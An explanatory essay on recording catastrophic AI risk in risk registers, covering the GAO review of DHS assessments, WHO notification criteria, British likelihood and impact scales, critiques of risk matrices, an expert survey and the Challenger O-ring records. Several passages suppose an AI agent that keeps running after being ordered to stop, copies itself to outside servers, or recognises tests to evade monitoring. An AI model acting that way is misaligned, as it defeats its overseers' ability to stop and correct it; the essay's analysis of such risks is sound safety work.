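In October 2023 President Biden ordered the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure to assess AI risks in their sectors within 90 days, and every year after that. CISA, the cybersecurity agency within the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), gave them a template. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the assessments in *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024).

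The auditors chose six activities from federal guidance on risk assessment and had experts inside and outside the office check the list. They then compared the list with all 17 assessments, which nine agencies had written for 16 sectors and one subsector, elections. They counted an activity as fully addressed if the assessment covered every element of it, and partly addressed if the assessment covered at least one but not all.

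| Activity | Result for the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| Documented the method | 15 fully, 2 partly |
| Identified uses of AI | 17 fully |
| Identified potential risks | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluated the level of risk | None fully |
| Identified safeguards | 16 fully, 1 not at all |
| Matched safeguards to risks | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

Only one assessment estimated likelihood. Most described how much damage an event could do, but without its probability, agencies couldn't work out a level of risk and had little basis for deciding which safeguards mattered most. This was partly because most agencies followed the template, which had no place for likelihood, the level of risk or links between safeguards and risks.

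The agencies had only ninety days to assess whole sectors, and CISA officials pointed out that there was little historical data on AI in infrastructure. Those are good reasons to give a wide range or to write "we don't know", but not to leave the question off the form, because a reader who finds no estimate can't tell whether the agency tried to make one.

CISA improved the template in August 2024, adding percentages or rankings and a way to link safeguards to uses of AI. The template still didn't fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. A DHS framework issued that November covered impact but omitted likelihood. DHS accepted the auditors' recommendation and expected to finish the remaining guidance by 31 March 2025.

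The work stopped after President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and ordered a review of infrastructure policy in March. DHS told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that nobody can develop sector assessments until the review is complete. In July 2026 the GAO still listed the recommendation as open, with an estimated completion date of 31 March 2027, which would mean the department took more than two years to finish correcting the template.

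### Four questions for an outbreak

Public health officials have a form for rare extremes that needs no percentages. Under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among nearly all countries, governments must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about events that might become an international emergency. As WHO's *National IHR Focal Points* explains, officials assess an event with the decision instrument in Annex 2 and have 24 hours after the assessment to notify WHO if it qualifies. Four diseases, among them smallpox and SARS, are always notifiable. For other events, officials answer four questions:

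1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

Two yeses are enough to require notification.

On 31 December 2019 the health commission in Wuhan, China, announced 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause, seven of them severe. It said investigators had found no clear evidence of spread between people. An official working through Annex 2 that day might have hesitated over the first question, because the commission reported no deaths, and over the third. The answer to the second was clearly yes, since a cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause is unusual. The answer to the fourth was probably yes too, because SARS had disrupted travel in 2003 and Wuhan is a transport hub. Those two yes answers made the event notifiable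 before anyone had publicly identified the virus or estimated the chance of a pandemic.

Under Annex 2, an unknown cause counted towards notification, whereas on the Canadian form it would have lowered the score. But Annex 2 can't ensure that a government reports promptly. WHO staff found the Wuhan announcement on the commission's website, asked China for information on 1 January and received a reply two days later.

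In 2009 Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues invited the responsible offices in 193 countries to use the instrument to judge ten fictitious events, and found that officials mostly agreed with one another. Their accuracy is less certain. Officials caught 80% of the events that deserved notification and correctly dismissed 50% of those that didn't, but the first figure is based on only five events and the second on four.

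A larger test used 175 real disease events. An investigator answered the four questions using only what people knew at the time, and three experts then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The instrument flagged 44 of the 46 events that were, but also 80 of the 129 that weren't, so nearly two-thirds of its alarms were false. The investigator's answers matched the experts' view 96% of the time on travel and trade, but only about half the time on seriousness.

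False alarms on that scale are tolerable because a notification takes little work and missing a pandemic does great harm. They would be less tolerable if each one set off months of work, or if countries reported far more events. More precise definitions of "serious" and "unusual" would reduce false alarms but might exclude a threat that nobody has seen before.

The questions work quite well for the hypothetical AI agent that keeps running on rented servers after its operator orders it to stop. An official could answer yes to the second and third questions on the first day without knowing why the agent kept running. However, Annex 2 applies only after something has happened, while the Canadian and American forms are supposed to identify bad projects before there is any event to examine.

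### The American worst-case rule

American environmental law once made agencies describe extreme outcomes in advance. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires an environmental impact statement before major federal actions that significantly affect the environment. Agencies often write a shorter assessment first to decide whether they need the full statement. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body overseeing the process, added a rule for missing information. If an agency couldn't obtain important facts, because the cost was exorbitant or the science didn't exist, it could still go ahead, but it had to describe the worst case and indicate how probable it was.

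Courts enforced the rule strictly. In 1983 a federal appeals court held that before approving an oil port project at Galveston, Texas, the Army Corps of Engineers should have analysed what would happen if a supertanker lost its entire cargo in the bay. Another appeals court applied the rule to herbicides that the Bureau of Land Management wanted to spray on forests in Oregon. Because scientists couldn't rule out that the chemicals caused cancer, the bureau had to consider what would happen if they did.

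The Council withdrew the requirement in 1986, complaining that it bred "endless hypothesis and speculation". The replacement required an agency to disclose what it didn't know, explain why the gap mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the impacts by generally accepted methods. The agency still had to consider low-probability catastrophic impacts if credible evidence supported the analysis and it wasn't pure conjecture. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1989 that the Act itself doesn't require a worst-case analysis. The 1986 approach was still in force when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010.

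The 1986 clause no longer applies across the government. In February 2025 the Council issued a rule withdrawing all its regulations under the Act, effective in April. Agencies now rely on their own procedures, in which they can keep the clause. The Act still requires them to consider reasonably foreseeable effects, but there is no common rule for how to treat an unlikely catastrophe. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference over how far their analysis should go, so a challenger will find it harder to win a case like Galveston.

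The argument for asking about the worst case is strongest when something physical limits the harm. A tanker can't spill more oil than it carries, so engineers can estimate how much coast the oil would reach and how many boats the clean-up would need. Those estimates are useful even to someone who thinks the spill will never happen. The 1978 rule also removed a bad incentive, because an agency that can leave out whatever it hasn't studied has a reason not to study the worst possibilities.

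In the herbicide case, nothing limits the possible harm the way a tanker's capacity limits an oil spill, so a determined critic can always propose another illness or a longer exposure. Officials then spend their time on remote scenarios while opponents sue over the ones left out. Readers may also remember the catastrophe but forget how improbable it was.

AI resembles the herbicide more than the tanker. The 1986 demand for credible evidence would keep out some of the speculation, but it would also make it easy for an agency to omit loss of control by citing the experts who consider it implausible. It is probably better to ask officials for the worst outcome for which they can describe a mechanism, a range for its likelihood, and whatever would stop the harm from growing. For an AI agent inside a company's network, they might write that it could copy itself to outside servers and that nobody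 has yet tested a way to shut those copies down. An assessor can record this without settling how likely it is, and the company can start testing shutdown methods immediately.

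## Scoring likelihood and impact

Most registers give each risk two scores, one for how likely it is and one for how much harm it would do. Assessors pick each score from a short list of bands and place the risk on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Some organisations also multiply the two scores to rank every risk by a single number. Scoring this way works tolerably well for everyday risks but badly for unlikely catastrophes, because the lowest likelihood band usually runs down to zero and the highest impact band has no upper limit.

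### Two British likelihood scales

British officials who assess AI can use at least two five-point scales. One is in the National Risk Register. Another is in the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published on 8 September for public-sector teams that design, buy or run AI products.

| Score | National Risk Register | AI Risk Management Toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 5% |
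| 2 | 0.2–1% | 5–20% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 20–50% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 50–80% |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 80% |

The register's three lowest bands all fit inside the toolkit's lowest one. The Cabinet Office made the register's scale logarithmic, with each band covering probabilities about five times as high as the band below, to fit very large differences onto one grid. The top band starts at only 25% because the Cabinet Office considers everything on the register fairly unlikely. The toolkit's bands are much closer to equal in width, which suits an ordinary software project, where poor data or a late delivery may well have an even chance of happening.

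The toolkit's guidance gives no time period for its percentages, so one team may estimate the chance over the coming year and another over the system's whole life.

The register assesses malicious risks over two years and all others over five, and this difference can change a risk's likelihood band. Suppose hackers have a 4% chance of crippling a payment system within two years, which is band 3. If the danger stays constant, their chance over five years is about 10%, which is band 4. Officials plot both kinds of risk on the same grid, so an attack can look less likely than an accident that happens equally often.

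### The toolkit's categories and workbook

Teams using the toolkit look for risks in nine categories: financial, legal and regulatory compliance, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability and governance, contestability and redress (whether people can challenge a decision), technical robustness, security, and risks to people and the environment. Each category has a list of questions. One under security is whether the AI system interacts with critical infrastructure. Loss of control has no category of its own, so different teams might well enter it in different places. It could go under technical robustness, security, or risks to people and the environment.

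The UK government supplies a spreadsheet workbook in which the team records each risk, its assessment and the actions planned to treat it. Teams that already have a suitable risk register can use that instead. The team scores each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and the workbook multiplies the two scores to give a result from 1 to 25. A department may also weight the scores, for example by giving less weight to financial risks in an internal system and more to whether staff can contest the system's output. A dashboard then summarises the project's risks.

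The UK government acknowledges that AI projects have little historical data to draw on, and recommends combining any existing records with model tests, expert judgement and trials in a safe environment. It also tells teams to identify as many scenarios as possible, "however unlikely they may seem". This is good advice, but the scoring largely wastes the effort because it gives every scenario with a probability below 5% the same likelihood score.

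Before choosing a treatment, the team compares the risk with its department's risk appetite, which is how much risk the department is willing to take. The example levels run from "averse" to "eager". For people and the environment, even the averse example rules out only projects with "a high chance" of harming wellbeing or the safety of critical infrastructure, so a project with a small chance of doing enormous damage could pass. This example needs replacing, and departments are free to write their own.

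### Scoring a 4% chance of catastrophe

A hypothetical AI agent that processes payments for a government department has a 4% chance of corrupting the payment records so badly that the department loses £2 billion. It also has a 30% chance of misfiling documents, which would cost £40,000 to correct.

On the toolkit's scales, the corrupted records score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, giving a product of 5. The misfiled documents score 3 for likelihood and 2 for impact, giving a product of 6, so they rank higher. But their expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is £12,000, more than 6,000 times lower than the £80 million for the corrupted records.

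The order would still be wrong with far less extreme figures. The smallest financial loss rated catastrophic in the toolkit is just over £1 million, and a 4% chance of that has an expected cost of £40,000. The largest loss with an impact score of 2 is £50,000, and a 30% chance of that has an expected cost of £15,000. The toolkit's order is correct only when the catastrophe is less likely. At a 1% chance, the £1 million loss has an expected cost of £10,000, so the £50,000 loss is the bigger risk.

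With the register's likelihood bands, 4% scores 3 and 30% scores 5. If the impact scores stay the same, the products are 15 for the corrupted records and 10 for the misfiling, so the catastrophe ranks first. The band boundaries have changed, but the department has learned nothing new about its agent.

The toolkit's lowest band is also too wide to show large changes in probability. Suppose engineers spend a year on safeguards and cut the chance of corrupted records from 4% to 0.0004%. The catastrophe becomes 10,000 times less likely, but the toolkit still scores it 5. A manager who judges the work by the score would conclude that it achieved nothing. The score also wouldn't change if the safeguards later decayed and the probability rose back to 4%. The register does distinguish these two probabilities, as bands 3 and 1, although it would also score 0.0004% the same as 0.19%.

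### Where the top impact band begins

Officials score the impact of a risk on the register in seven areas: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The UK government says the most severe consequences drive the overall impact. Its *National Risk Register* (2025) gives example thresholds for deaths, casualties and cost, which match those for a "moderate" impact in the 2026 edition. The toolkit's own thresholds are far lower.

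| Score | Register: deaths | Register: cost | Toolkit: financial loss | Toolkit: downtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | Millions of pounds | Under £10,000 | Under 1 hour |
| 2 | 9–40 | Tens of millions | £10,000–£50,000 | 1–4 hours |
| 3 | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions | £50,000–£200,000 | 4–8 hours |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | Billions | £200,000–£1 million | 8–24 hours |
| 5 | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions | Over £1 million | Over 24 hours |

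The toolkit rates a service outage of more than a day as catastrophic. It gives the same rating to spending more than £100,000 on training or increasing complaints by more than 8%. The scoring table has no measure of deaths or injuries. These thresholds are reasonable for a manager running one project, since losing £1 million could easily end it, but they become misleading when the scores are used outside the project. The Government Digital Service encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with the science department's central risk team. An official reading that log would need the underlying figures to tell whether a catastrophic score of five referred to an expensive training course or a dangerous AI agent.

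The register's top band starts at a more sensible point but has no upper limit. For deaths, the upper limit of each lower band is about five times that of the band before it. If officials continued that pattern, level 5 would stop at 5,000 deaths and level 6 at 25,000. Covid-19, which killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, would be level 8. An AI catastrophe that killed a million would be level 9, and level 11 would cover the death of everyone in the country. At present, all of these score 5. A planner who prepares for a typical level 5 emergency cannot tell from the score that one entry could be a thousand times worse than another.

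When a risk has several possible outcomes, teams using the toolkit can either take the highest impact score or calculate a weighted one. If an agent's failure scored 5 for business and 1 each for staff, the public and reputation, the equally weighted score would be 2. Taking the highest score is safer for catastrophic risks because a weighted score can hide a severe impact.

### The case against risk matrices

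The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox set out the main objections in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Most matrices colour their cells, with green for low priority and red for high. Cox's minimum requirement was that every risk in a red cell should have a higher expected loss than every risk in a green one. Many popular designs fail this test. He also calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases fewer than one in ten.

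Cox's requirement matters for catastrophic AI risk because it implies that no cell in the lowest likelihood column can be red. The column includes probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, so even its most severe cell contains some risks with a smaller expected loss than some risks in the green cells. A designer can still colour that cell red as a precaution, and there are good reasons to do so, but the colours then no longer follow expected loss. Designers can avoid this problem by adding more bands at the bottom of the likelihood scale, so that a one-in-a-hundred catastrophe doesn't share a cell with a one-in-a-billion catastrophe.

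Matrices can also rank risks worse than chance. Cox imagined a two-by-two grid with likelihood and severity each running from 0 to 1 and divided at 0.5. A risk is "low" if both values are under 0.5 and "medium" if only one is above it. In his example, more severe risks are always less likely, and the two values add up to 0.75. A risk with a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 is medium, and its expected loss is 0.035. A risk with 0.375 for both is low, yet its expected loss is 0.14, four times as much. Every medium risk in this example has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so a manager would do better choosing between them at random than following the matrix. The example is artificial, but large disasters are usually rarer than small ones.

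Multiplying scores introduces a separate error when the scales are logarithmic. Each step up the register's likelihood or deaths scale multiplies the probability or the number of deaths by about five. Either step raises expected deaths by the same factor, so an assessor who wants the scores to follow expected deaths should add them. A risk with impact 5 and likelihood 1 has a sum of 6, as does a risk that scores 3 on both. If the first kills a few thousand people at most, the two have roughly equal expected deaths. But their products are 5 and 9, so multiplication gives the moderate risk a higher score than the extreme one. The error is larger for risks that could kill far more people, because the top impact band has no upper limit.

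The government plots the register's risks without multiplying their scores, but readers sometimes multiply them. Professional Security, a trade magazine, did so with the 2025 edition to illustrate the trouble with matrices. Failure of the national electricity grid scored 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood, and a disaster in the Overseas Territories scored 3 for impact and 5 for likelihood, so both came to 15. The tie is fairly reasonable, because the sums of the scores are also equal. The grid failure would cost about a hundred times as much but is about twenty times less likely, so the expected costs differ by a factor of about five. The main objection is that a shared score is useless to a planner, since restarting a national grid and sending relief to a distant island require entirely different preparations.

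Later researchers have mostly agreed with Cox and looked for fixes. *Improving Risk Matrices* (Levine, 2012) argued for logarithmic axes, which the register uses but the toolkit's likelihood scale does not. *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014) examined matrices from the oil and gas industry and found that arbitrary design choices could change which risks ranked highest. *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices* (Duijm, 2015) proposed a chart with continuous scales, so that assessors could plot their estimates instead of sorting them into categories.

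### Why people still use them

A committee can use a matrix to sort 87 risks in an afternoon, even though many of its members will be doctors, police officers or engineers who have never calculated an expected loss. Much of the sorting doesn't require fine distinctions. A hospital needs backup generators whether the chance of a long power cut is 2% or 4%. Cox himself asked for matrices to be used with caution and with a careful explanation of the judgements behind each rating, but didn't call for abolishing them.

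Matrices also make disagreement visible. Suppose three assessors put the risk of an AI agent escaping in bands 1, 3 and 4. When they compare notes, they find that one of them assumed the agent had no internet access, which someone can then check. All three could have signed a paragraph calling the risk "low but non-negligible" without noticing that they disagreed.

This benefit disappears if the register records only the final score. The Cabinet Office gives each score a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside events that could change the result. In the risk summaries, lines extending from each dot show how uncertain the assessors were. This is better than a bare number, and the toolkit could easily copy it. But for sensitive risks, the government plots several scenarios as a single dot at their average position, so an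 extreme scenario averaged with milder ones could easily look moderate.

The defence is strongest when the matrix is a first sort and someone then examines the serious cases properly. It is much weaker when a department ranks its risks by product score and works down the list until the money runs out. For catastrophic hazards, a simple rule would prevent most of the damage from scoring: any risk with the top impact score gets a separate written assessment, whatever its likelihood band, and the register keeps the original percentage alongside the score.

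### When a tiny estimate is wrong

Keeping the percentage helps only if it is reliable, which is doubtful for very small probabilities. An event with a one-in-a-billion chance happens too rarely for anyone to measure its frequency, so the figure has to come from an argument that may contain a mistake.

The philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg worked out the consequences in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Their main case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people feared that it might destroy the Earth, and physicists had published arguments that the chance was minute. Let X be the disaster and A the proposition that the safety argument is sound. Then

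P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The probability of a disaster, P(X), is the sum of two parts. The first is the probability of disaster if the safety report's argument is sound, P(X|A), multiplied by the probability that the argument is sound. The second is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the probability that it is flawed. A safety report normally gives only P(X|A), and readers mistake it for P(X).

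Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹. Suppose also that one such argument in a thousand contains a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. Both of those figures are 10⁻³. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.000000001 + 0.000001 ≈ 10⁻⁶

The overall chance is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in the analysis, so the total would barely change even if the analysts' refined calculation gave a probability of exactly zero.

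Checking the argument is therefore more useful than improving the number. If reviewers halve the chance of an undetected flaw, they halve the total risk. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion helps much more. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk drops to about two in a billion. Full independence is rare, though, because two teams of specialists have often read the same textbooks and made the same assumptions.

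Flaws of this kind happen even in careful work. In 1954, American weapons designers expected one of the two forms of lithium in a hydrogen bomb to contribute almost nothing to the explosion. Their arithmetic was correct, but they had left out a reaction through which that lithium contributed a great deal. The Castle Bravo test was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

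Arguments about AI are much less secure than arguments in nuclear physics, so the second part of the formula matters more. A developer might put the chance of losing control of a model at 0.0004%, because the model behaved well in testing and monitors would catch it if it misbehaved. A sceptical reviewer might give that argument a 20% chance of being wrong, perhaps because the model can recognise a test, and put the chance of losing control in that case at 2%. The total is then about 0.4%, a thousand times the developer's estimate. This would move the risk from band 1 to band 2 on the register but leave it in band 1 on the toolkit.

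The reviewer's 20% and 2% are also guesses, and someone determined to raise an estimate can always pick larger ones, which is a reason to record each number separately so that others can challenge it. The formula can also lower an estimate. Suppose an argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%, but there is a 30% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the real chance is 1%. The overall estimate then falls to about 35%. Finding a flaw in an argument that a system is safe or dangerous doesn't prove the opposite.

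### Asking 272 experts

When assessors have no accident record and no trustworthy calculation, they can ask experts. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own if they wish. Anonymity makes it harder for a prominent expert to sway the others. The study ran three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

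The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from privacy loss to misaligned AI. Each person rated only the subjects they said they knew, so the number of ratings per risk varied from 34 to 163. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the five years to September 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert could, for instance, put 40 points on "substantial" and 10 on "catastrophic". This avoids one weakness of a matrix, which requires a single impact score even for a risk that might turn out mild or terrible.

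Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The first two thresholds are equivalent only if a life is valued at $100,000, but American transport regulators use a value of more than $10 million. At that value, $100 billion corresponds to fewer than 10,000 deaths. An expert who expected an expensive wave of cyber attacks and one who expected an engineered plague could therefore assign the same number of points to the catastrophic category.

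The experts gave estimates for two scenarios. Under business as usual, companies and governments continue their current practices but add no further safeguards. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. The table below gives the average probabilities of catastrophic harm. The first five rows are the risks with the highest average severity. Misalignment is the study's category closest to loss of control.

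| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average of at least 10%. With pragmatic mitigations, five were still above 10%, including environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment (counted as one risk), and none fell below 5%. The largest drops were for risks that started high. Saeri and colleagues note that those risks may be easier to reduce, or may just have had further to fall.

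The study also shows that an average score can obscure differences in the chance of catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities and competition have the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5, although their chances of catastrophe differ by five percentage points. Misalignment has a higher chance of catastrophe than false information but is not among the top five by severity. A scale from 1 to 5 treats the step from "severe" to "catastrophic" as no bigger than the step from "negligible" to "minor". A register that ranks AI hazards by average severity would have the same problem.

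The percentages describe what the panel believed. Saeri and colleagues write that they are not calibrated frequencies, meaning that nobody has checked whether events that these experts give a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time. The study's public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is worded less carefully, with a heading stating that 18 risks "carry" a probability of at least 10%. The paper's confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, roughly 17% to 26%, shows how far the average might move with a different sample of similar experts, but it wouldn't reveal a bias that such experts share.

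The estimates may be too high. Some participants nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk probably worry about it more than their colleagues do. In earlier forecasting research, subject specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a good track record did. The paper describes its results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but a difference that large can move an estimate down a whole band on the register, since a tenth of 21.5% is about 2%.

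These estimates are too imprecise to rank risks with similar probabilities. A difference between 11% for centralisation of power and 12% for weapons doesn't justify moving money from the first to the second. The register wouldn't separate them either, because with pragmatic mitigations all 24 risks would fall in the same cell of its matrix, with a likelihood of 5–25% and the highest impact score. Readers also can't combine the figures into a probability that at least one catastrophe happens, since the risks overlap and the experts never estimated that probability.

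Expert estimates are good enough to decide whether a risk needs serious attention, because they are so far above the usual limits for tolerable risk. Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, suggested in 2001 that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if a major industrial activity has more than a one-in-5,000 chance of causing one each year, or about 0.1% over five years. Even if the experts had overstated the danger fifty-fold, the chance would be 0.2%, twice that limit, for a harm that could be thousands of times worse.

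They also give an assessor numbers to use instead of an adjective. The invented loss-of-control entry, LOC-01, had "remote" in its likelihood field. British intelligence analysts use "remote chance" to mean at most 5%, and the UK government applies the same vocabulary to malicious risks on the register. The panel's average for misalignment was about 17%, or 9% with pragmatic mitigations. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the entry concerns one developer's agent and the survey covers the whole world. The assessor may also have good reasons to think the experts are too pessimistic. In that case, the field should contain a percentage, a time period and those reasons, so that the next reviewer can check the estimate.

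## Status fields: open, accepted, closed

The status field in LOC-01 is "open". Managers often read that field first because it shows whether anyone still has work to do. Once somebody changes it to "closed", the hazard drops off meeting agendas and the checks that depended on it stop. People argue about scores but rarely reread closed entries, so a wrong status can go uncorrected for a long time.

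Thacker's list of the fields that MIL-STD-882E requires doesn't specify permitted values for the status field, and organisations use their own terms. Each change of status should require its own evidence, whatever terms an organisation uses.

| Change | What someone should have to produce |
|---|---|
| Proposed to open | A description of the hazard, an owner and a review date |
| Open to accepted | The remaining risk, the reasons for living with it, an authorised signature, and the conditions under which the acceptance lapses |
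| Open to closed | Proof that the hazard has gone, checked by someone other than the owner |
| Open to transferred | The number of the entry that now covers the hazard, and its owner's agreement |
| Accepted or closed to open | New evidence from an accident, a test or a change in the system |

"Accepted" and "closed" are easy to confuse. If the manager of the metal workshop decides that rolled edges cost too much, she can accept the risk of cut hands, but the panels stay sharp. She should review the entry when the workshop starts cutting thicker steel, and she can close it when every panel has a rolled edge. A waiver is narrower than either. It lets people go ahead on one occasion despite a rule that would stop them, and the hazard's status stays "open".

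### Who may accept a risk

The military standard combines severity and probability into four levels of risk: high, serious, medium and low. A Defense Department instruction, quoted in slides from NDIA (2014), names a more senior person to sign the risk acceptance at each higher level. The programme manager must record the acceptance before exposing people, equipment or the environment to the hazard. For an accident that the standard classes as catastrophic, which can mean a single death, the rules are as follows.

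| Probability of the accident | Risk level | Who must accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, probable or occasional | High | The Component Acquisition Executive, the top buying official of a military service or agency |
| Remote | Serious | An official at the level of a program executive officer, who oversees several programmes |
| Improbable | Medium | The programme manager |
| Eliminated | None | Nobody |

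Closed status is hard to reach. According to NDIA slides, warnings and training can never qualify a hazard as "eliminated", and "improbable" generally means a chance below one in a million. For example, a workshop that hands out gloves lowers its risk but can't close the entry.

The standard, as reproduced in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, requires a representative of the system's users to agree formally before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. For an aircraft, the representative speaks for the pilots. An AI developer could copy the rule by asking for agreement from the staff whose network the agent will run in. Finding a representative for everyone else a catastrophe would harm would be much harder.

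An acceptance is valid only for a given configuration of the system, used in given conditions, as another set of NDIA slides points out. For LOC-01, a signature for an agent that can read code would lapse when the developer let the agent spend money or replaced its model. The standard also expects procedures for informing the risk staff of such changes. AcqNotes' *Element 8 Manage Life-Cycle Risk* quotes the standard's suggestion that risk staff take part in configuration control, the process engineers use to approve system changes. A company that updates its models every few weeks would need a similar process, or its acceptances would soon be out of date.

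New evidence can also raise the assessed risk of a system already in service. If a hazard in a fleet of aircraft moves up to "high", the department's policy is to ground the whole fleet until the top official accepts the risk, according to Air Force slides from NDIA (2015). The aircraft may then fly again even if nobody has repaired anything. The rule is therefore weaker than it sounds, but it does require a senior person to sign for the risk before flights resume.

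The signatory depends on the estimated probability, for which an appendix to the standard suggests numerical bands. In the previous section's example, the developer's 0.0004% chance of losing control of a model would count as "remote" and send the decision to the middle tier, while the sceptical reviewer's 0.4% would count as "occasional" and send it to the top. If the developer lowered its estimate to below one in a million, the manager running the project could sign alone. Whoever prepares the estimate therefore has some influence over who reviews it, so a sensible developer would use the reviewer's figure to choose the signatory.

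The catastrophic class has no upper limit, so a faulty ejection seat and an agent that could kill a million people would go to the same official if they were equally probable.

### Challenger: six waivers and a closure

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in the right-hand booster rocket. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, were supposed to seal that joint. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reconstructed how NASA had recorded the problem over the previous three years.

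In December 1982 NASA put the joint into "Criticality 1", its category for a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Tests had shown that the joint could bend open under pressure and leave the second ring unable to seal. Since NASA's rules required backups for most systems, officials approved a waiver in March 1983, about a week before the next launch. Several managers signed a document that classed the joint as having no backup but kept relying on the second ring, which they later testified they had still expected to work in all but the worst cases.

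A flight in February 1984 came back with charred O-rings, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, opened a problem report. Engineers calculated that hot gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In the laboratory, a ring had held pressure with 0.095 inches missing. Because of this margin of about 5%, the damage was recorded in March as no reason to delay future launches.

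In June 1985 inspectors took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the first ring had lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum. It had never sealed, and gas had begun to erode the second ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded in July by imposing a launch constraint. Under a 1980 Marshall memorandum, an open problem this serious blocked launches until engineers resolved it or showed that it wouldn't happen on the next flight.

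Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. He told the commission that he understood a constraint as a duty to present the latest data at the review before each flight. Brian Russell, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the rocket motors, thought a constraint meant that a launch couldn't proceed until everyone agreed the problem was under control. He hadn't known there was a constraint for this problem. NASA's senior management apparently hadn't known either, although the agency's rules required that they be told.

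The constraint also covered only the nozzle joint. The joint that failed on Challenger was a field joint, between two segments of the motor, and it had its own problem report, which listed launch constraints as "none". Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that the damage had shown that his analysis of the nozzle joint was wrong, and that he should also have doubted the similar analysis of the field joint.

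Russell recalled that in December 1985 Marshall's director of engineering wanted problems closed if they had been open for six months or more. Russell wrote a memo with 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problems, and some of those reasons were tests that Thiokol had not yet run. On 10 December, Thiokol sent NASA the request to close them and stated in the same letter that the problem would not be fully resolved for some time. Russell answered "Because I was asked to do it" when the chairman asked him why anyone would close a problem that a team was still trying to fix.

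Marshall's tracking staff logged the request on 18 December. On 23 January, five days before the launch, they recorded the problem as "considered closed". Mulloy and his colleague Lawrence Wear testified that this was a mistake, because they had rejected Thiokol's request and the staff had acted on it while it was still under review. At each readiness review, a quality representative was supposed to tell managers which problems were open, but nobody reported this one for Challenger because the system showed it as closed. In the hearings of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), a staff investigator who read out the nozzle report noted that its status was apparently still marked "open", above a final entry that listed the problem as closed.

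The closure probably didn't cause the launch on its own. Six earlier flights had gone ahead with the entry open, and the manager who waived the constraint each time could have waived it again. But an open entry would have put the O-rings on the agenda when cold weather made them more dangerous than usual. Of the twenty flights with joints at 66 degrees Fahrenheit or warmer, three had heat damage to the rings. All four flights at 63 degrees or colder had such damage, and Challenger's joints were at about 31. NASA and Thiokol had all these figures, but on the night before launch their managers compared only the damaged flights with one another, which hid the link between cold and damage.

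The commission judged that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk because they "got away with it last time". A waiver form can make this harder by requiring new evidence for each renewal and a more senior signature for the second. Under those rules, Mulloy could have waived the constraint once, perhaps twice, before someone at headquarters had to be told about it.

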